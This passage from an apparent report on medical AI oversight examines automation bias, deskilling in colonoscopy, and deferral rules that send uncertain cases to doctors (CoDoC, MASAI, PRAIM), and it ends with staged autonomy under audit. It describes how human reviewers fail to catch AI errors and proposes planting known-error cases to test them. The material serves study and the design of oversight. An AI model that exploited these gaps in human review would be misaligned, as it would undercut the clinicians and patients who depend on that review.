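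Radiologists also departed from good advice. If the rates in the table apply to the 40 test images, the inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% of them correctly, while someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. They accepted most of the wrong suggestions but still misgraded about a fifth of the images that came with a correct one. BI-RADS has several grades, so many of these errors may have been between neighbouring grades.

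An AI can also mislead reviewers when it fails to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment on cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. With the AI, they also spent less time looking at the cases. According to Sánchez, the study involved only ten readers from Britain's National Health Service and 60 exams, which the researchers had chosen to include many AI errors. The result is still worrying for services that tag exams as "normal", since a radiologist may look less carefully at an exam with that tag.

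False alarms had a different effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The AI raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Inexperienced radiologists rated the falsely flagged spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it, and they recommended more than twice as many follow-up MRI scans when they used AI. Very experienced radiologists rated the spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

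Yet the inexperienced radiologists found 69% of the real aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. Any remedy that made them trust the AI less might have reduced this gain.

Two of the nine also said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Better judgement would not change what they do, because they already judge the finding correctly.

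### Whether the machine is to blame

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan, in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who have studied the weaknesses of AI resist its errors. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

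Doctors who got the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The planted errors probably did more damage than these averages suggest, because they affected only three of the six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it scored about 62% on the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

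The trial compared wrong advice with right advice. Both groups had the LLM, so the trial cannot show that the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. Suppose doctors working alone would have scored 75%. Advice that was wrong in half of the cases would then have lowered their score by less than two points, while flawless advice would have raised it by about ten. If the harm grows in proportion to the share of wrong advice, an LLM that erred in one case in ten would have raised their score to about 83%. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped, but it does show that training of this kind was not enough.

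Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object more broadly that bad information misleads doctors whatever its source. A mislabelled blood sample or a confident but mistaken referral letter might have lowered the scores just as much. A 2021 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, supports this. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, but some believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups.

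If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, "automation bias" is a slightly misleading name for something doctors do with any adviser who is usually reliable. It is still a problem for human review, because doctors ask colleagues about a few difficult patients, while an AI may give an opinion on every patient, and the doctor has to catch its mistakes. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors lack a way to tell good advice from bad, teaching them to be wary of machines doesn't address the problem.

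Doctors in a working clinic may also treat AI advice differently than volunteers solving written cases do. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a hospital trial in which researchers checked whether doctors who received an LLM's assessment simply adopted it. The researchers could hardly distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors who had received no assessment, so the doctors were evidently not copying the LLM wholesale. But nobody had planted errors in the assessments, and the comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the doctors would have caught one.

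### Trying to make trust match accuracy

The most direct remedy is to show doctors which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, marked with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three LLMs from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

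A cue that changes from case to case has an advantage over a general warning because it can make doctors more suspicious of wrong answers without making them equally suspicious of right ones. It is less clear whether this cue did so, since the 7.6-point figure averages over right and wrong answers. Half of the cases contained an error, and at that error rate almost any increase in suspicion helps. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same cue could do harm if it also led doctors to reject a few more correct answers.

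The errors may also have been unusually easy for the traffic light to detect. The researchers had put them into ChatGPT's advice by hand, so the three other LLMs were unlikely to make the same ones. Errors that LLMs make by themselves are harder to detect because models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green. The doctors who saw the cues also had, in effect, the opinions of four models instead of one, so the gain may have come from the extra information rather than from closer attention.

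Hospitals can also ask doctors to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which clinicians were more likely to defer to the AI's recommendation if they saw it first, particularly when it came with an explanation. Experienced clinicians also deferred more, which surprised the researchers.

Deferring to the AI is a mistake only when the AI is wrong. In Selin Everett's trial, clinicians scored about as well when they saw the AI's diagnosis first as when they gave their own first. Answering first also doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, radiographers always gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and its feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when it was wrong.

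Writing down an answer first could also encourage algorithm aversion, because people tend to defend a position they have taken. Ethan Goh's team found that doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4, and suggested as one possible explanation that the doctors had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, though the trial did not test this. The doctor also has to work through every case in full, so the AI saves no time. However, the hospital gets a record of both opinions, which it needs to distinguish a doctor who agreed with the AI from one who gave in to it.

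Some designers go further and force the user to stop and think. The software might hold back its answer for a while, or ask the doctor to name a finding that does not fit the proposed diagnosis. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such designs on people deciding how to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. The designs reduced overreliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but participants preferred the ones that helped them least. If a hospital adopted such a system, busy staff would probably look for ways round it.

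Reflection also has limits as a cure for diagnostic error. Pausing for 30 seconds will not help a doctor think of a rare disease they have never heard of. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do, and that efforts to train doctors out of those biases have had inconsistent results.

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. A stated probability helps only if it is accurate, and explanations did little to protect the clinicians who worked with a deliberately biased model. Accountability can make reviewers either less or more likely to follow the AI. Both radiologists who would follow up an aneurysm they did not believe was there felt accountable, and this made them more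 inclined to do what the AI suggested.

### Paying attention when errors are rare

These remedies depend on the reviewer still looking, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns in a brief that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers.

Lack of time is part of the problem. With AI, the radiologists studied by Kim and colleagues took an average of 136 seconds per brain scan, down from 179. In Al-Bazzaz's study, the average fell from 21 seconds per mammogram to 13. Hospitals buy these systems partly to speed up reading, and an experienced radiologist may need only a moment to dismiss a clear image. But once a hospital fills the saved time with more patients, a doctor who looks twice at a doubtful case falls behind. Doubtful cases take longest to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education in the age of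 generative AI, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. At the extreme, reviewers just sign off within seconds, as reportedly happens at some American insurers.

The rarity of cancers that the software misses is harder to fix than lack of time. In the German screening programme, radiologists found a cancer in only about one of every 7,700 exams that the software had tagged "normal". A radiologist who read 100 such exams every working day would find one about every 15 weeks. On all the other days, careful reading and a quick glance would seem to give the same result. A radiologist who did miss a cancer might find out two years later or never, so nothing in the daily work would teach them to look harder.

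Al-Bazzaz's study shows how strongly readers respond to the frequency of what they are looking for. Other radiologists had read the same mammograms years earlier during ordinary screening. They found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists, reading without AI from a list in which half of the women had cancer, found 81% of the cancers but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women. The researchers believe that the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and unintentionally began to call more images suspicious. The readers also had no earlier images for comparison, and their false alarms affected no real patients, which may explain part of the change. A reviewer who almost never finds an AI error is in the opposite position and has good reason to demand more evidence before objecting.

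Airports partly address this with software that inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage, then notifies the screener. Threats therefore turn up more often, and missing one has an immediate consequence. A hospital could add old cases with known diagnoses and wrong AI answers to a radiologist's list, provided that nobody could mistake them for current patients. Too many planted cases would lead radiologists to raise false alarms, as Al-Bazzaz's readers did.

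Planted cases would also make it easier to interpret how often doctors overrule the AI. Sánchez proposes studying this rate as a possible safety indicator but warns against using it alone. A rate near zero may mean that doctors approve everything without looking, or that the AI makes few errors. If the doctors catch most of the planted errors, they are probably checking its work, which would suggest the second explanation.

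### Losing a skill

A reviewer who relies on an AI for long enough may get worse at the task itself. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the live video. Doctors commonly measure quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

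Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began to use such a system at the end of 2021. According to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, the 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the system arrived, chance decided which examinations they did with AI and which without. The researchers compared the examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* also gives the rate with AI:

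| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's introduction | 28.4% (226 of 795) | not in use |
| After the AI's introduction | 22.4% (145 of 648) | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had recorded. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Sánchez lists changes over time, differences between the patients and seasonal variation as possible causes. The data run from September to March, so the study largely compares autumn with winter.

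In Poland, endoscopists working with AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months before, even though AI had raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% in an earlier randomised trial led by Alessandro Repici. The Polish endoscopists may have become less attentive even with the AI switched on. Or the patients who came in winter may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rates both with and without AI even if no one had lost skill. The gap between 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it is small enough to be due to chance.

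Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, went further in The ASCO Post. He suggested that the doctors who worked without AI in earlier trials might have performed below their normal level because they used it on other patients, in which case the trials would have overstated the benefit of AI. According to a critique published by the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison groups had been using AI. The critique does include a possible mechanism for such a decline. In an experiment with colonoscopy videos, viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking suspicious spots. An endoscopist who gets used to waiting for the marks might keep searching less of the picture when the AI is off.

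Such a habit would fit the speed of the Polish decline better than forgetting would, because someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. If the problem is where doctors look, a few sessions without AI might restore the old habit. Nobody has shown how long the decline lasts.

In a later prospective comparison of 4,712 matched patients, however, half of whom had a colonoscopy with AI, detection in the procedures without AI did not decline over time. Endoscopists who already found many adenomas kept improving in procedures without AI, and those who found few showed no significant change. This comparison was not randomised either. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial based on Norway's endoscopy registry, notes that some studies in ordinary practice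 have cast doubt on whether AI raises detection much. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk supported by one worrying study. That study concerns a task that depends on searching a moving picture, so its result may not apply to tasks such as reading a patient's history.

### Skills that doctors never acquire

All 19 Polish endoscopists had learned to find adenomas before they had AI. A trainee who uses it from the first day has no earlier skill to lose, so a before-and-after study would find no decline, and the trainee's results might even look excellent. In the aneurysm experiment, the inexperienced radiologists matched or exceeded their seniors' sensitivity with the AI but found only 69% of the aneurysms without it. If they always trained with it, they might still find only 69% on their own ten years later, and their hospital would have no reason to notice until the AI was unavailable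 or missed something.

An experienced doctor who has become careless needs practice, while a trainee who has never learned to search a scan needs teaching. Trainees also need to read enough cases without AI to make mistakes and find out about them. Sánchez proposes randomising whole training programmes to earlier or later use of AI, then testing the trainees on difficult cases without it. Until someone runs such a trial, the fear that a generation of doctors will be unable to work alone rests more on analogy than on evidence.

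For doctors who are already trained, Sánchez suggests regular practice without AI and periodic checks of their unassisted performance, but presents both as untested proposals. Radiologists could practise on archived images with known outcomes, without risk to patients. Unassisted practice is harder to arrange for colonoscopy, because doctors would have to switch off the AI for real patients, who would lose whatever benefit it brings.

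The effect is also hard to measure. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in a single endoscopist's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 examinations done without AI before it introduced the technology and another 820 after. All 19 Polish endoscopists together performed fewer than that in either period. A clinic could pool its doctors' results, as the Polish researchers did, but it would learn only that detection had fallen, not which doctors needed practice.

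## Sending only the uncertain cases to a doctor

Radiologists who check thousands of correct answers for every wrong one have little reason to keep looking hard. A screening service can spare them some of this work through deferral, in which the system passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them itself. The radiologists can then focus on the exams where their judgement is most likely to improve the result. This only helps if the system's risk estimates are sound and the doctors do better than the system on the exams they receive.

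### When a case is worth a doctor's time

The idea is older than medical AI. In 1957, C. K. Chow studied when a machine that reads characters should reject a character instead of guessing. Researchers now call the choice not to answer a reject option. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, so the machine should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between.

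In cancer screening, a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a woman has cancer, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Clearing her has an expected cost of pM, and recalling her for tests has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Let D be the full cost of having a doctor decide, including the doctor's time and the harm from the doctor's own errors. The system should refer her to the doctor when both of its own options cost more than that:

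the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F > D

If M = 1000, F = 10 and D = 2, in any unit, clearing a woman is worse than sending her to the doctor when p is above 0.002, and recalling her is worse than sending her to the doctor when p is below 0.8. The doctor therefore sees every woman with a probability between 0.2% and 80%.

| Probability of cancer | Cost of clearing | Cost of recalling | Cheapest choice |
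|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 9.99 | Clear |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | Doctor, at 2 |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | Doctor, at 2 |
| 90% | 900 | 1 | Recall |

The doctor helps most when the probability of cancer is about 1%, because clearing the woman and recalling her are then almost equally good choices. At 50%, the system is far less sure whether she has cancer, but recalling her is clearly better, so the doctor helps less. The rule therefore selects cases in which the right action is uncertain, which need not be those in which the diagnosis is most uncertain.

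A shortage of radiologists raises D and narrows the range. At D = 5, the doctor sees only women with probabilities between 0.5% and 50%, and at D = 10, the doctor sees nobody. Since fewer than one in 100 women screened have cancer, the lower threshold determines most of the workload. If the service lets the system clear women alone, that threshold also determines which women's images nobody looks at.

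### When the stated risk is wrong

The rule depends on p being accurate. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, which they usually are not, and later researchers found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

Suppose the true risk is ten times the stated risk, and 10,000 women each receive a stated risk of 0.1%. That figure implies ten cancers among them and an expected loss of 1 for clearing each woman, so the system clears them all. In fact 100 of them have cancer, and the expected loss is 10 per woman, compared with 2 for sending her to a doctor. The lower threshold should have been a stated risk of 0.02% instead of 0.2%, and the system clears every woman between those two figures when a doctor should have seen her images.

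The same error does less damage above the lower threshold. If a woman's stated risk is 1% but her true risk is 10%, a doctor still reads her exam and may see the tumour. Below the threshold, no doctor reads the exam and the woman has no further tests, so the mistake stays hidden until she develops symptoms or comes for her next screening.

This system is not calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, one in ten patients given a 10% probability of disease has it. A system can rank patients well without being calibrated. Dividing every risk by ten leaves the women in the same order, so the AUC, which depends only on the order, does not change. A hospital that chose the product with the highest AUC could still set a dangerous threshold.

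To check calibration, a service can group exams by the risk the system assigned and count the cancers in each group. This is hardest for the women the system clears, because their cancers are few and appear over the following years. If a service expects ten cancers among 10,000 women, chance could produce from about 4 to 17. The service would notice a tenfold error, but it could easily miss a true risk 50% higher than the assigned one.

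A stated risk can also be correct on average but too low for some patients. Suppose 10,000 women are each given a risk of 0.1%, and ten of them have cancer. The average is correct. But if eight of the ten are among 2,000 women with dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see, the risk in that group is 0.4%, twice the threshold for referral to a doctor.

Calibration can also fail after a distribution shift, which is why Kelly and colleagues had to reset the thresholds of Google's mammography system when they ran it on new patients in London. Even a system well calibrated on ordinary images may fail on a strange one. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguous cases, in which similar inputs have different correct answers, from novel ones, which differ from anything in the training data. A broken sensor could produce a novel image,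 and the model might give it a high confidence score, so a rule based on that score would not refer it to a doctor. One remedy is a separate filter that compares each image with the training data before the model scores it. This filter does not detect ambiguous cases, so a service may need both the filter and the confidence rule.

### Predicting when the doctor will be right

The invented example used the same referral cost, D, for every woman, which is unrealistic because the expected cost of a doctor's misses rises with the woman's risk. At a risk of 50%, misses alone would cost 2.5 even if the doctor missed just one in 200 cancers. Suppose instead that the doctor's time costs 1 and that the doctor misses one in five cancers. Referral then costs 1 + 200p, even if the doctor never raises a false alarm, and is worthwhile only between about 0.1% and 4%. For a woman with a risk of 10%, recalling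 her at once costs 9, while having the doctor decide whether to recall her costs 21. The upper threshold has fallen from 80% to about 4% because the doctor might wrongly send home a woman who has cancer.

Real doctors are probably less likely to miss cancers that an AI scores highly, since many of these are easy to see. A good rule therefore needs an estimate of how well the doctor will do on each kind of case. Researchers call methods that supply this estimate "learning to defer". *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the standard version, which treats all errors as equally bad. The system should defer if the expert's chance of being right about the case is at least as high as the probability the model assigns to its own best answer.

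Comparing the model's confidence with doctors' accuracy can reverse the choices that a reject option would make. If a model gives its answer a probability of 70% and doctors are right about such images 60% of the time, the case should stay with the model. If the model gives 95% and doctors are right 99% of the time, the case should go to a doctor. To make this comparison, developers need past cases that include both the correct answer and a doctor's decision.

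### CoDoC

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. An earlier study by Christian Leibig and colleagues, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, had shown why the approach was promising. They tested an AI system on old mammograms and found that its sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points lower than radiologists' and its specificity 2.0 points lower. They then simulated letting the AI decide only the 63% of exams with very low or very high scores, leaving the rest to radiologists. This combination had a sensitivity 2.6 points higher than the radiologists' alone and a specificity 1.0 point higher. Screening had found all the cancers in the test, so the result does not show how the combination would handle cancers that radiologists had missed.

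Leibig's team looked for score thresholds that gave good combined results, while CoDoC directly estimates where doctors outperform the AI. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) says that CoDoC needs only three items for each training case: the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true answer from a biopsy or other follow-up. It does not need the image, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product that the manufacturer does not allow anyone to alter.

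From these cases, CoDoC estimates how often the clinicians and the AI were right at each score. A setting controls how much weight sensitivity gets relative to specificity. Because cancers are rare, the raw counts vary erratically from one score to the next, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. It then defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better, typically in the middle of the range. Smoothing made little difference when there was plenty of data, but it helped with an American dataset that had only 26 cancers for training.

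Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, tested CoDoC on the past exams of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. In this comparison, deferred exams went to the usual two readers, with a third opinion where necessary:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
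| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, no AI | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The setting that reduced false alarms cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms than with two readers, although the specificities in the table give a reduction of about a fifth. The setting that found more cancers also produced about ten more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. The researchers still counted its specificity as no worse because they had allowed a margin of five percentage points. In a screening programme, a loss of five points would more than double false alarms.

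CoDoC also adapted to differences between patients that were not in its inputs. In women over 70, the AI's specificity was much worse than the first reader's. CoDoC deferred more of these women's exams to a doctor, even though it did not have their ages. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but the first reader alone still did better.

The researchers also tested five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Dhaka. The X-rays are used to decide who should have a sputum test. Deferring some cases to radiologists reduced false alarms for three of the systems. It did not help the two best systems, which were far more accurate than the radiologists.

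To find out whether a better rule could have succeeded, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC defer on as many as ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases. That training inflates the results, so they show the most that any rule based on the score could achieve. For the two best systems, even that rule hardly outperformed the AI alone. The radiologists may still have been right about some of the X-rays that these systems misread, but the score did not indicate which ones. A hospital could run the same check before paying radiologists to read deferred cases.

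These results come from simulations with historical readings, in which the British radiologists had read every exam in its ordinary order. A radiologist who received only deferred exams would see a much higher share of cancers. Radiologists who received such a list from Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found more cancers than the original readers had, but also raised many more false alarms. The deferral rule therefore changes doctors' error rates. Its thresholds depend on those rates, so a service would have to measure the rates again after introducing the rule.

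### Newer methods

CoDoC either leaves a case to the AI or has a clinician read it without AI. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option, which is to send the case to a doctor together with the AI's advice. Choosing case by case whether to show the advice makes sense because it improves some readings and worsens others. The study covered 14 conditions on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI alone was right in 92.0% of judgements, radiologists alone in 91.9% and radiologists with AI in 92.3%. The best system with all three options reached 97.5% while sending 38% of cases to a doctor. The version with only two options did no better than the AI alone.

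Such a large gain from three nearly equal sources needs confirmation on a larger set. Because different radiologists had read different images, Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one imaginary expert, who is probably steadier than any real one. They repeated the experiment on two larger collections, but had to simulate how doctors would do with AI advice. The accuracy measure also gives equal weight to a missed fracture and a false alarm. A version of the system given only the condition in question, without the X-ray or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a list of which conditions to leave to the AI, which to a doctor, and which to both.

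A doctor's accuracy also varies during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their method tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers to the expert less when accuracy drops. It did better than standard learning to defer on three tasks, including diagnosing chest X-rays, but the experts whose accuracy drifted were simulated.

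In breast screening, the method would get feedback too late to detect that a radiologist was tired that day. A biopsy confirms a cancer days or weeks later, and a missed cancer may take years to appear. Planting old exams with known diagnoses in the radiologist's list could provide faster feedback. Even then, deferring less often to a tired radiologist would leave more decisions to the AI, including some that the service had wanted a person to make, so giving the radiologist a break might be better.

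When several doctors are available, the system also has to choose which one should see each case. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses the tendency of such systems to send most cases to a few experts. In a hospital, this could overload the best radiologist and leave the others with little practice. Training is also expensive, because the usual method needs every expert's answer to every training case. Ten radiologists and 10,000 images would require 100,000 readings. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes asking only some of the experts about each case.

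### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a cautious form of deferral on 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. A radiologist read every mammogram, and in the AI group the risk score decided only whether a second radiologist read it too. In the rule, D was the cost of the second radiologist, and the alternative to deferring was to rely on the first.

According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the exams in the AI group had a single reader. That works out at 1.1 readings per exam instead of 2, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44% reduction that the trial measured. Gommers and colleagues report the final results, to which the table adds the detection rates given by *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*:

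| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which is the closest measure of what screening missed, although some of these cancers were too small to see or had not yet formed at the time of screening. They also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Counting only the cancers found at screening would not have shown whether removing the second reader caused harm, because that count omits any cancer that a single radiologist overlooks.

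There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI support if it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result narrowly met this standard. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is reassuring, but the trial reported these differences only descriptively.

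The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it is less direct evidence of benefit. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 additional cancers found per 1,000 women, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. If some of the additional cancers would never have caused symptoms, finding them raised the measured sensitivity without helping those women. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel took as a sign of real benefit. Many might otherwise have appeared at the next screening round or later, when treatment could have been harder, but two years of follow-up is too short to show how many.

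MASAI also changed the number of readers and the marking of suspicious areas in the image at the same time. Together, these changes worked about as well as or better than using two readers, but the trial cannot show whether a single radiologist without the marks would have done as well on the low-scoring exams. A service that also used fewer readers but bought software without good marking would be relying on an arrangement the trial did not test.

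### The German study

PRAIM, the German study, used AI differently. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for the software's maker, Vara, describe two separate models. The first tagged exams as "normal", with a threshold meant to cover about 60% of them. The second triggered an alert, known as the safety net, for about the most suspicious 1.5%. The remaining exams had neither a tag nor an alert.

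The alert reverses the order of deferral. The doctor decides first, and the software prompts a second look if its result differs strongly from the doctor's. Radiologists saw alerts on fewer than 1% of the exams in the AI group, but the alerts they accepted led them to 12% of the cancers found in that group. They also spent more time where the software directed them, with a median of 99 seconds on exams with an alert and 16 seconds on those tagged normal.

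Showing the alert afterwards also protects the radiologist's first judgement from the AI's influence. The "normal" tag can influence that judgement, because it is visible before the radiologist opens the exam. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce false alarms through automation bias. Under the invented figures used above, finding one cancer justifies up to 100 false alarms. Overruling the tag produced about 94 false alarms per cancer found, so it was barely worthwhile even before counting the time radiologists spent reading all the other exams tagged normal.

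Unlike MASAI, the German study did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the tagged exams with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, for practical reasons such as being able to enlarge all four images at once. As a result, 59% of the exams in the AI group had a "normal" tag, against 53% in the comparison group. The comparison group therefore contained a larger share of women likely to have cancer.

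In the raw figures, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis, and instead weighted the exams so that the two groups matched in the AI's tags and in which radiologists had read them. The rates then became 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). An upward correction makes sense because the AI group had started with the easier exams. The researchers also ran the same analysis with a sham intervention in place of AI and found a difference of only 0.8%, which suggests that the method was sound. But more than half of the reported gain depends on the correction, and weighting cannot remove a bias that the researchers did not record.

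The additional cancers also differed from those in Sweden. The German programme found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. The increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. In MASAI, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ. The German programme may therefore have found more tumours that did not need treatment, although finding carcinoma in situ early can also prevent an invasive cancer later.

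The German researchers did not yet have figures for interval cancers, so their study cannot show whether detecting more cancers meant missing fewer. Those figures will also help judge the 1,156 alerts that radiologists saw and rejected. If few of those women develop cancer, the radiologists were right to overrule the software and spared many of them unnecessary tests. If many do, the exams did need a second look, but the radiologists still misjudged them.

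## Letting a system act alone, in stages and under audit

A deferral rule determines which cases a system decides by itself, but a hospital also needs grounds for letting it decide any cases alone. The usual approach is to have a doctor approve every answer at first and to reduce the checking as evidence accumulates. The hospital then needs to know how much evidence justifies each reduction in checking, and how to tell if it has reduced it too much.

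### From approving every case to checking a few

Utah has put such stages into contracts with companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division can agree not to enforce a particular state rule against one company for a limited time, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One agreement lets Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and gels through an app. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two physicians at first review every prescription before it goes out. Later, the AI sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacist, and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the final phase, physicians review a sample of at least 10%.

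A hospital that followed the same path would need different evidence at each step:

| Stage | When a doctor looks | Evidence needed before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | Before the answer takes effect | Good results on past cases, and on current ones without affecting care |
| Review of every case afterwards | Days later | Very few serious errors, counted by reviewers who have shown that they catch planted ones |
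| Review of samples | Days or weeks later, for some cases | No sign of harm when the hospital follows up the patients |
| Autonomous use without routine review | Only if something seems wrong | Few misses among patients the system cleared, over a period long enough for misses to appear |

The biggest change for patients comes when review moves from before the decision to after it. A doctor who reviews a prescription a week after it is issued cannot stop the patient from taking the first dose. This matters much more for a drug that can disturb the heartbeat than for a cream that may redden the skin. The Utah office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer could cause harm that is serious or hard to undo.

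### AMIE waits for approval

Google's AMIE outscored primary care doctors on treatment plans in simulated visits and has since been through two versions of the supervised stage. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a version that may question patients but may not tell them what is wrong or what to do about it.

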